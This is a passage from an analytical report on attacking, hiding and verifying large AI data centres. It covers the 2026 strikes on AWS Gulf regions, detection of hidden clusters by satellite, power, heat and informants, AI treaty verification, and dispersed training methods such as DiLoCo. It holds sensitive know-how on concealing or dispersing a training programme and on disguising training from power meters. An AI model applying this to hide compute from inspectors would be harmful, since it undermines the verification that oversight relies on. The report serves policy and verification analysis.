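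The September notice came six and a half months after the first strike. Damage accounts for only part of that time. Tom's Hardware pointed out that repairs were risky while fighting could resume, and that a chip shortage might hold up replacement parts. AWS did not say how many servers it lost, so outsiders cannot separate the time needed for repairs from the time spent waiting until it was safe to start. The first cluster at Colossus 2 was running eight months after land clearing began, so an owner in a hurry might do better to build somewhere safer than to repair a site under threat.

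### Customers moved faster than the repairs

The AWS storage service S3 keeps data in several zones and can survive the loss of any one. It kept working after the first UAE zone failed, but errors multiplied when the second failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the loss of several zones at once unprecedented, and explains that the usual plans for recovery within a region failed as a result.

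By 3 March, software changes had allowed customers to store and retrieve new files in the UAE, but many older files remained unavailable until AWS could repair the hardware. The company advised customers to move to other regions, and by September most customers in the affected UAE zone had moved, using backups or data they could still copy.

According to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS began urging customers in Bahrain to move their workloads elsewhere after the first strike, and most did so before the second zone failed about a month later, in April. Most customers' service was therefore interrupted for weeks at most, although the site was out for more than half a year.

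Those who stayed fared much worse. In *Impaired Cluster Operations*, MongoDB told its database users that their workloads in Bahrain had stopped and could not be moved or backed up. Anyone whose only copy was there could not recover it. The outages also disrupted some banks. An Oracle executive told The National that some customers, such as banks, would need regulators' approval before moving a national cloud service abroad (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

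### Investment continued, with changes

The data centre industry stayed in the Gulf after the strikes. Construction generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that in July the United States let two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without an export licence until April 2027. Oracle said in October that it had added a couple of data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia over the previous six months and would open more.

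New commitments are a better test of confidence than continued construction, because a company with a half-built site has good reason to finish it. The evidence on new commitments is mixed. The UAE had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are now likely to spread it across the country, according to four people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had not signed a lease by September, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the forum user BenLurkin in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The excerpt does not establish that the strikes were the reason.

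Oracle has also become reluctant to disclose where its Gulf data centres are. Sceptics predicted that owners would respond to strikes by dispersing their data centres and becoming more secretive about them, and damage to a handful of buildings was enough to start both. The two companies were protecting ordinary businesses from an enemy that had threatened to strike again, rather than trying to hide a forbidden project.

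### How far the case applies to an AI cluster

The AWS sites ran general cloud services, so customers could move their many separate jobs one at a time. A large training run is a single job, which its owner can resume only on another large cluster with spare chips. How quickly AWS customers moved is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a developer with one big cluster could resume work, but a better guide for a company with several.

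The length of the outage may apply more directly to an AI cluster, since it also depends on power, cooling and a sound building. But an AI cluster's chips are more expensive and more densely packed, so the same fire or flood could destroy much more. The owner of a site worth tens of billions of dollars would also have more reason to repair it quickly. One case is not enough to tell which of these differences matters more.

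Iran also had a different purpose from an attacker trying to halt an AI project. *Gulf defences unprepared for Iranian drones, analysts say* (Rabechault, 2026) quotes Camille Lons of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who thought Iran wanted its neighbours to press Washington to end the war. Iran could pursue that aim without knowing which jobs a data centre was running or keeping it closed for any particular time, but an attacker trying to halt an AI project would need to do both.

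Even so, the loss of the Bahrain region resembles the later stages of the campaign against Leuna, the German fuel plant, because the second attack came before engineers had repaired the damage from the first. Iran could also follow the results on AWS's public status page. The owner of a secret AI programme would publish no such page, so the attacker would have to assess the damage itself.

### Air defence and spare capacity

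AWS uses guards, fences, cameras and alarms to protect its sites from intruders. Host governments were responsible for defending the sites against drones and missiles, but the expensive systems they had bought were designed mainly for other threats. By 3 March the UAE had counted more than 800 drones and nearly 200 missiles. Rabechault reports that such drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and that many of the missiles Gulf states fired at them cost several hundred thousand.

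That ratio is a serious problem for a government defending a whole country, but less so for the owner of a very large data centre. At $500,000 each, 800 interceptors would cost $400 million, about 1 per cent of the price of a gigawatt of computing power. The owner is likely to run short of interceptors to buy before running short of money. Ukraine has found cheaper methods, including acoustic sensors and drones that intercept other drones, and Gulf states could adopt them. The attacks on AWS do not test the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" that no defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles.

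Spare capacity protects the work even when the building is lost. If a programme has n equal sites and wants to lose k of them without slowing down, it can use at most this share of its total capacity:

(n − k) / n

An operator with three sites must keep a third of its capacity free to survive the loss of one, and two-thirds to survive the loss of two. AWS had little spare capacity in the UAE, and after the first zone failed, customers moving to the other two sometimes had to wait or accept a different type of machine. For a developer with three one-gigawatt sites, keeping a third of its capacity idle would tie up about $38 billion. It would be cheaper to fill the reserve with work that can stop in an emergency, such as minor experiments or some services to users.

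### Burying a data centre

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in "Superintelligence Strategy" that underground data centres would be slow and costly to build and hard to expand. Germany's experience in the Second World War supports them on speed and cost. Many of its underground factories were unfinished when the war ended, and digging cost far more than building in the woods. But burial did protect Mittelwerk, the tunnel factory that made V-weapons.

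Cost alone might not deter a government from burying a data centre if it expects AI to bring it dominance. If burial tripled the $12 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site's land, buildings and utilities, the site's total cost would rise from $38 billion to $62 billion, which a superpower could still afford.

Time is probably the greater obstacle. Suppose a state starts digging a hall to match today's largest site and finishes it in three years. If the record for compute at a single site kept doubling every seven months, the largest site above ground would by then have about 35 times as much compute as today's. Newer chips would give the buried hall more compute than its designers planned, but its power and cooling would limit the gain, and enlarging it would mean digging again.

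Iran's underground sites show that the protection burial gives also depends on the attacker. American bombers put the buried plants at Fordow and Natanz out of action, which few other countries could have done. The enriched uranium in the tunnels at Isfahan probably fared much better, because stored material can remain usable behind a blocked entrance for months, whereas an enrichment plant has to keep running.

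Like the enrichment plant, a working cluster is vulnerable because it needs a constant supply of electricity and a way to release its heat. Backup copies of the weights and spare chips need neither, so a state could bury them quickly and cheaply. The UAE seems to be making a similar distinction. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that officials are considering underground or mountain sites for facilities that hold highly sensitive data, such as military information. For the campus as a whole, they are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. These measures may be enough against drones but would do much less against the bombs that wrecked Fordow.

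## Whether a hidden AI data centre can be found

To bomb a data centre, an attacker must know where it is. Unless it plans to bomb every large one, it must also know what each is used for. The biggest sites are hard to hide, but smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary buildings. If a government hid a cluster as large as the leading ones of mid-2024, outsiders might not find it.

### What the public record reveals

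Epoch AI's map of large data centres is a useful test of how much outsiders can find. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all American, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent. The rest may be missing only because the researchers look for the largest sites first and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. But the test is fairly easy, since most owners announce what they are building.

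The search usually starts with an announcement, a news report or a permit. In Mississippi, for example, the researchers knew only which county Amazon had chosen. They looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The combination of outdoor cooling machinery, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse.

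Cooling equipment can also indicate a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Epoch AI first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling equipment outside, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

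The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite pictures on two known sites. The developer of the first, a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August. At the second site, Colossus in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although the owner had been offered permits for 15.

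In both cases the analyst knew where to look. A picture of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The report concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poor for finding an unknown data centre or watching one already running. Cost is also an obstacle for private researchers. At $15 per square kilometre, the low end of the prices the report quotes, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, and the largest powers have their own satellites.

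### How detection depends on size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways of detecting facilities of four sizes. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) The table gives its findings for satellite images of sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last column shows how long each site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft agreement, if it ran at peak 16-bit speed, which real training does not reach.

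| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Can analysts pick it out in satellite images? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Yes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually, by its cooling plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Seldom | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No | Nearly 4 months |

A hidden data centre becomes easier to spot at about 10 megawatts, where cooling towers start to make economic sense. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and a row of cooling towers on a building that small looks odd. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3 per cent of American commercial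 buildings have central chillers. At that rate, a country with five million commercial buildings would have 150,000 candidates.

The evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one experiment, in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

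Other methods can fill some of the gaps, but most of them need more access.

| Method | Access it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Small sites look ordinary |
| Photographs from aircraft | Permission to fly over, or a covert flight | Sharper, but still show only the outside |
| Electricity records | Help from the power company | Many other customers have similar loads |
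| Intercepted communications | Varies | Most training traffic never leaves the building |
| Vibration and sound sensors | Equipment near the site | Can confirm a suspicion but not search a country |
| Permits, sales records, staff and informants | Varies | Small sites leave fewer traces |

Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The American government has counted 137 such mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably too low. Electricity records can therefore shorten a list of suspected sites but cannot identify an AI cluster. They are also of little use to an attacker, because a hostile state is very unlikely to let its power companies share them.

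Heat may be more useful, since satellites can measure it without permission. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the roofs, chillers and substations of a working data centre would probably be visible to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can make out heat sources 3.5 metres across. It leaves testing this to future research. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a known site started running.

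People may reveal what instruments cannot. Suppose each of n employees has an independent chance p of telling a foreign government about the site. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent with a staff of 200 and 18 per cent with a staff of 20. These figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because one employer vets and watches all the staff, so their chances of leaking are not independent. The effect of staff size still helps to explain why informants are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. However, informants may come forward too late. Iraq's crash effort to build a nuclear bomb came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, five years after it began.

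All these estimates are for sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think that actively concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They did not study concealment closely and describe the uncertainty as large. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents was the size of the leading data centres in mid-2024 and is about 7 per cent of the size of Colossus 2 today.

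### What the missing chips could add up to

Chip sales are another kind of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly one million unaccounted for.

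They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would need every missing chip in the world, and those chips are more likely to be scattered among many small buyers.

The upper limit of one million missing chips is also uncertain, because the reduction from 4.5 million is a judgement and nobody has traced the difference. Chips with a known owner may also be in an unknown building. The site map that Koopmanschap and Barten used accounted for only 15 per cent of the chips, so for most of them Epoch AI could name an owner but not a location. A government could order a well-known company to put its chips in a secret hall, and none of those chips would be counted among the missing million. The limit is therefore more informative about smugglers and obscure buyers than about a great power with its own AI industry.

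How much a hidden cluster matters depends on how much compute a dangerous project needs. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected from current trends that the largest training run two years later might use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A secret cluster of 100,000 would be far too small for such a run. But if the computation needed for a given result falls threefold every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, that cluster would be enough for the same job about three years later. Outsiders are therefore fairly likely to detect a bid to be first, MAIM's main concern, if it needs a record-size cluster. They are much less likely to detect every project that MIRI wants to prevent, because its draft agreement requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A state might also link several small clusters, so no single site would need to be large.

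### Data centres on the seabed

Underwater sites are a useful hard case because water hides almost everything analysts look for on land. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) assessed whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and whether others would notice. They used published specifications and order-of-magnitude calculations, and took no measurements at sea.

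An undersea cluster of 100,000 chips would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 sealed pods of about two megawatts each. Microsoft's full-scale trial, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, used 0.24 megawatts and had no GPUs. Submarine cables can deliver enough power, and seawater is good for cooling. Repairs are the main difficulty, because many common ones require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips on land, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

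Teague and colleagues found that an underwater data centre would be hard to detect once it was running. In most coastal waters, its waste heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C, so thermal satellites would probably detect it only in shallow, calm water. An underwater microphone might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, which is less than the 22-kilometre width of the coastal state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at similar frequencies, so an investigator would probably need sonar to confirm the source. Satellite photographs and radar cannot show the submerged pods themselves.

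An underwater data centre would be much easier to detect during construction than once it was running. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need, and satellites can track them. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels, and satellites can see those too. Frequent repairs would keep bringing ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible for a rich state that cares more about secrecy than cost, but less likely than a hidden site on land. An attacker would therefore have its best chance of finding an underwater site before the chips were running, when it would also know least about what the owner meant to do with them.

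### What the chips are doing

Finding a site does not reveal its purpose, as American analysts learned from Iraq's enrichment plants. The purpose of a data centre is even harder to determine, because the same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model within the same day, without any change to the building. An attacker worried about a particular project needs evidence from inside, whether from a spy, a stolen document or an instrument.

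One such instrument is an electricity meter. During training, the chips calculate for a moment and then pause to exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's supply could pick up this rhythm, even when it drifted. For each setting, they simulated 200 five-minute recordings of a site mainly training a model and 200 of a site mainly serving users. If the meter took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of the training recordings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others.

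With a 1 per cent error rate and 288 five-minute periods in a day, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms daily. For longer periods, Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results into a stricter test, which they set to flag no more than one innocent site in 1,000. They also simulated operators who tried to disguise their training. The most effective disguise they tried hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of the runs. In a small training trial on a real chip, the disguise also required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

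Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large AI site, so all the detection rates come from simulated power data. They built their own model of a site serving users and have not checked it against real recordings. The method detects a regular rhythm in the power data, so repetitive work other than training can trigger it. It cannot tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

The meter might also miss much of an intelligence recursion, the trigger that supporters of MAIM care about most, because its power use could look like that of an ordinary service for customers. Any training runs that the AI systems started could still show up. Above all, someone has to install the meter and protect it from tampering, which an inspector could do at a declared site but an attacker looking for a secret one could not.

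### Heat and noise compared with uranium

Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, as they did in Syria. AI training uses electricity and produces heat and noise, but these all stop when the chips are switched off. None of them leaves a residue that could show an inspector which model was trained there.

A large AI cluster uses far more electricity than a hall of centrifuges and must get rid of the heat, so it is easier to notice while it is running. Chips are also like uranium in that nobody can copy them. An inspector with a complete list of chips could check whether any were missing, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, but no such list exists.

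### Following the chips instead of searching for buildings

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require AI chips to be kept in monitored buildings, and any chip factory whose output the coalition could not track would have to stop production. The argument for tracking chips is that a data centre can be disguised as another kind of building, whereas advanced chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines.

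Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree. They divide the problem into three tasks: stopping misuse at monitored sites, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden sites. As the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the first two to stay manageable, because inspectors can follow each chip whatever the size of the building, and finding hidden sites to become unmanageable first. However, if tracking new chips works, states need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins.

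That one search would still have to cover millions of chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their claim that chip tracking works at any scale assumes someone tracks every chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes random checks instead, in which inspectors would confirm the owner and location of a sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. The number of missing chips matters much more with this method. If 100,000 of 20.2 million chips had gone missing, a random sample of about 600 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 60,000 for the same chance. Either way, they would learn that chips had disappeared but not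 where they were, which an attacker would need to know.

Random checks are one part of a larger plan, which draws on 18 expert interviews and covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. States would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Other states would then use six largely independent layers of evidence to check that the declarations were true and complete.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
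|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Current designs may be easy to hack |
| Network taps | Trusted devices sample the data passing between chips | Still needs development |
| Physical sensors | Meters check that power use fits the declared work | Still needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
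| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that any one of the six layers, once fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. They consider satellite images a less robust supplement. The three layers that depend on people are closest to being ready. Network taps and physical sensors could be added to existing chips, but security features are built into the chip, so a serious flaw in them could mean replacing it. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

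They also point out that a cheat will choose the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, the whole system would be only about 40 per cent effective. Better meters and secure chips at declared sites would therefore give little help to an attacker who fears a secret project, unless they made it harder to obtain chips for such a project.

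Declarations would also give a potential attacker a list of targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They could do this partly because each had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. A data centre provides no such deterrent, so a state that expected an attack on its AI programme would have a reason not to declare its sites, much as Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed plants.

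## Whether AI training can be dispersed over many sites

A state that expects an attack might spread its AI chips over many buildings, as Germany spread its aircraft industry in 1944. Until recently this would have made training a large model almost impossible, because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need far less communication, and small companies and volunteers have used them to train models over ordinary internet connections. However, the largest well-documented run of this kind used only about a thousandth as much computation as a leading developer's run.

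### Why training has been concentrated

In each step of training, a model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how to adjust every weight to make the model predict that text slightly better. Engineers call this set of adjustments the gradient. To speed up training, they give each of several groups of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, so that every copy changes in the same way, and move on to the next batch.

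A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share it must pass partial results to one another during each training step. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. Every chip must also wait for the last message to arrive. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work on the biggest clusters of OpenAI and Microsoft, reports that the slowest messages determine the speed of the largest runs. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expects data movement to limit runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations even inside a single data centre.

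A simple example shows what distance does. Suppose several sites are training a model with 100 billion parameters (another word for weights), stored at two bytes each. The gradient is then 200 gigabytes, and sending it over a 10-gigabit link takes

200 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

If each step takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips then wait 160 seconds for the exchange and are idle 94 per cent of the time. If the sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, the chips compute for 5,000 seconds before each 160-second wait, which adds about 3 per cent to the training time. A common way of averaging the results sends about twice as much data over each link, which would double the overhead to about 6 per cent.

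### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes exchanges this rare. All sites start with the same weights, θ. Each of the M sites then trains by itself on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, after which site m has slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites calculate the average difference:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

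DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and adds part of the change from earlier rounds. This produces a better model than subtracting Δ from θ, which would only average the sites' weights. Every site starts the next round from the same new weights.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computation as one site to get the same result, and if that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. By the same rule, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much.

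Developers can also shrink each message by sending only the largest changes, heavily rounded, and saving the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Covenant-72B* to shrink each message by a factor of 146.

A newer version of DiLoCo from Google removes most of the waiting. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, ignores any group of chips that has dropped out, and lets it catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes models of two, five and nine billion parameters that were trained with eight such groups and scored about as well on standard tests as models trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that the 1.5-fold penalty may be avoidable, though test scores are a coarse measure and nine billion parameters is small by current standards.

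They also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. Training split across eight separate groups of chips spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training adapted to cope with failures. The simulation returned failed chips to service after a delay, so it does not measure the effect of losing a site for good. But the method limits the damage from an air strike as it does from a faulty chip, because the other seven groups carry on without a restart.

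### The largest runs so far

The table lists three runs in which participants trained a model over the internet. The totals for the last two assume about six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text that a model processes as a unit).

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Total operations | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once | Computing 82% of the time |
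| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at once | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² | 330 over the whole run | 63% of a central cluster's output from the same computing power |

The efficiency figures are not directly comparable. The first two measure the share of time the chips were busy, and leave out any loss in how much the model learned from each step. The third compares the amount of text processed with the amount a cluster of H100 chips in one place would have processed.

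Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues say this was possible over connections with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second. But the settings they describe imply updates of about two gigabytes each, and fetching 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes, so each participant presumably had several such connections.

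Pluralis-8B is the more surprising technical result, because most of its contributors used consumer graphics chips and they joined or left more than 1,200 times in 40 days. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages and gave each contributor only one, so no machine had to hold the whole model. In Covenant-72B, every participant held a full copy. This required at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, at about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B* by Macrocosmos, another developer. Macrocosmos announces there that it has scaled distributed training to 100 billion parameters.

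Training a large model across many sites is weak evidence that dispersed training works unless the run was also long. The company 0G describes a test of the DiLoCoX method on a model with 107 billion parameters. The test lasted only 4,000 steps, and the developers simulated the slow connection in software.

Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B scores about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Its training took roughly a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. The run used only about half the computation at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training, but far more than the level at which monitoring would begin.

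Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading developers' runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this before 2030. It thinks the methods would probably work at that scale, but doubts that small companies and volunteers could gather enough chips.

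That obstacle does not apply to a government that already has the chips. Leading companies have had no reason to train over the internet, because they can afford data centres where training is more efficient. The threat of an air strike, or a treaty banning large runs, would be a reason to disperse training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a government that broke such a treaty to do so covertly, possibly by dispersing its training. The records so far were set by groups with few chips, so they are a poor guide to what a state could do.

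### A few linked campuses or many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects of this kind from training runs that a large company spreads over several of its own clusters. The distinction matters to an attacker because a company's clusters are enormous and easy to see.

Companies can link such clusters with their own fibre-optic cables and keep exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that distance in glass fibre. With enough cable, the sites could exchange the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model in about a quarter of a second, after every five seconds of computing. These exchanges would add at most five days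 to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

Nobody has built anything that large, but companies have begun to link their sites. In one test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they can work as one system, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*. Meta's Prometheus is a group of linked buildings, and Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta has already trained models on its first stage. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect sites. Companies are linking sites because it is hard to find enough electricity and cooling in one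 place, so this form of dispersal is likely to spread whether or not anyone threatens the sites.

Spreading training across linked campuses gives an attacker more targets but doesn't make them harder to find. In Epoch AI's plan, each site would draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, many times the level at which a data centre becomes conspicuous. The owner would mainly gain resilience, since the loss of one of 23 equal sites would remove about 4 per cent of its computing power.

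Small sites could be much harder to find. If a state divided 100,000 H100-equivalents among 20 buildings, each would hold 5,000 and use about five megawatts, half the level at which analysts can usually identify a data centre by its cooling plant. At 30 per cent of peak speed, a single cluster of 100,000 would need a little over six months to match the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. Twenty sites using DiLoCo would need about 11 months if the 1.8-fold penalty held. That estimate could be too optimistic, because nobody has publicly trained a model of that size with such rare exchanges between sites.

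### What an attacker would miss

Suppose that an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 sites, independently of the others, and destroys every site it finds. With n sites and a probability p of finding each one,

average number of survivors = n × (1 − p) = 20 × 0.2 = 4

chance of finding them all = pⁿ = 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

For an even chance of finding all 20, the attacker would need a 97 per cent chance of finding each one.

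Four surviving sites could continue the run from the last saved weights. If the strike came halfway through the 11-month run, they would need about 21 months to finish it, compared with less than six for all 20 sites. The strike would therefore delay the run by about 15 months if the owner added no chips and the attacker did not find the remaining sites in the meantime.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the sites are independent of one another. The same ministry may have bought all the chips, the same engineers may have set up every site, and one network has to connect them. A single informant or set of sales records could therefore expose the whole programme. The table compares three possibilities.

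| How the attacker finds the sites | Average number of survivors | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each one independently, with a chance of 80% | 4 | 1% |
| A 30% chance of getting a complete list; otherwise as above | 2.8 | 31% |
| An 80% chance of getting a complete list; otherwise nothing | 4 | 80% |

The first and last rows have the same average but very different risks. With independent searches, the attacker almost always destroys most of the programme and almost never all of it. If everything depends on one source, the attacker usually destroys the whole programme but finds nothing one time in five. A shared weakness can work against either side, because a disguise that fools the attacker at one site may fool it at all of them.

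The attacker also might not know that there were 20 sites. In 1991 American planners thought they had dealt with most of Iraq's nuclear sites, but more than half were not on their list. A purchasing record would help here too, because it could show how many chips to look for. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

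### What dispersal costs the owner

Dispersing training over many sites can require extra computation. If every site holds a full copy of the model, each also needs enough memory for it. Splitting the model among sites avoids this, but the sites must then communicate during every training step.

Dispersed sites must also exchange data that a single cluster would keep inside one building. With the settings that Lidin and colleagues describe, each participant in Covenant-72B would have downloaded about 37 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or some 2.5 terabytes a day. A larger model would need more. Many businesses move that much data, so the volume alone would not identify an AI project, but regular exchanges among the same 20 buildings might help an intelligence service that already suspected one of them. Cutting the connections would also interrupt the exchanges, although each site could keep training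 alone for a while.

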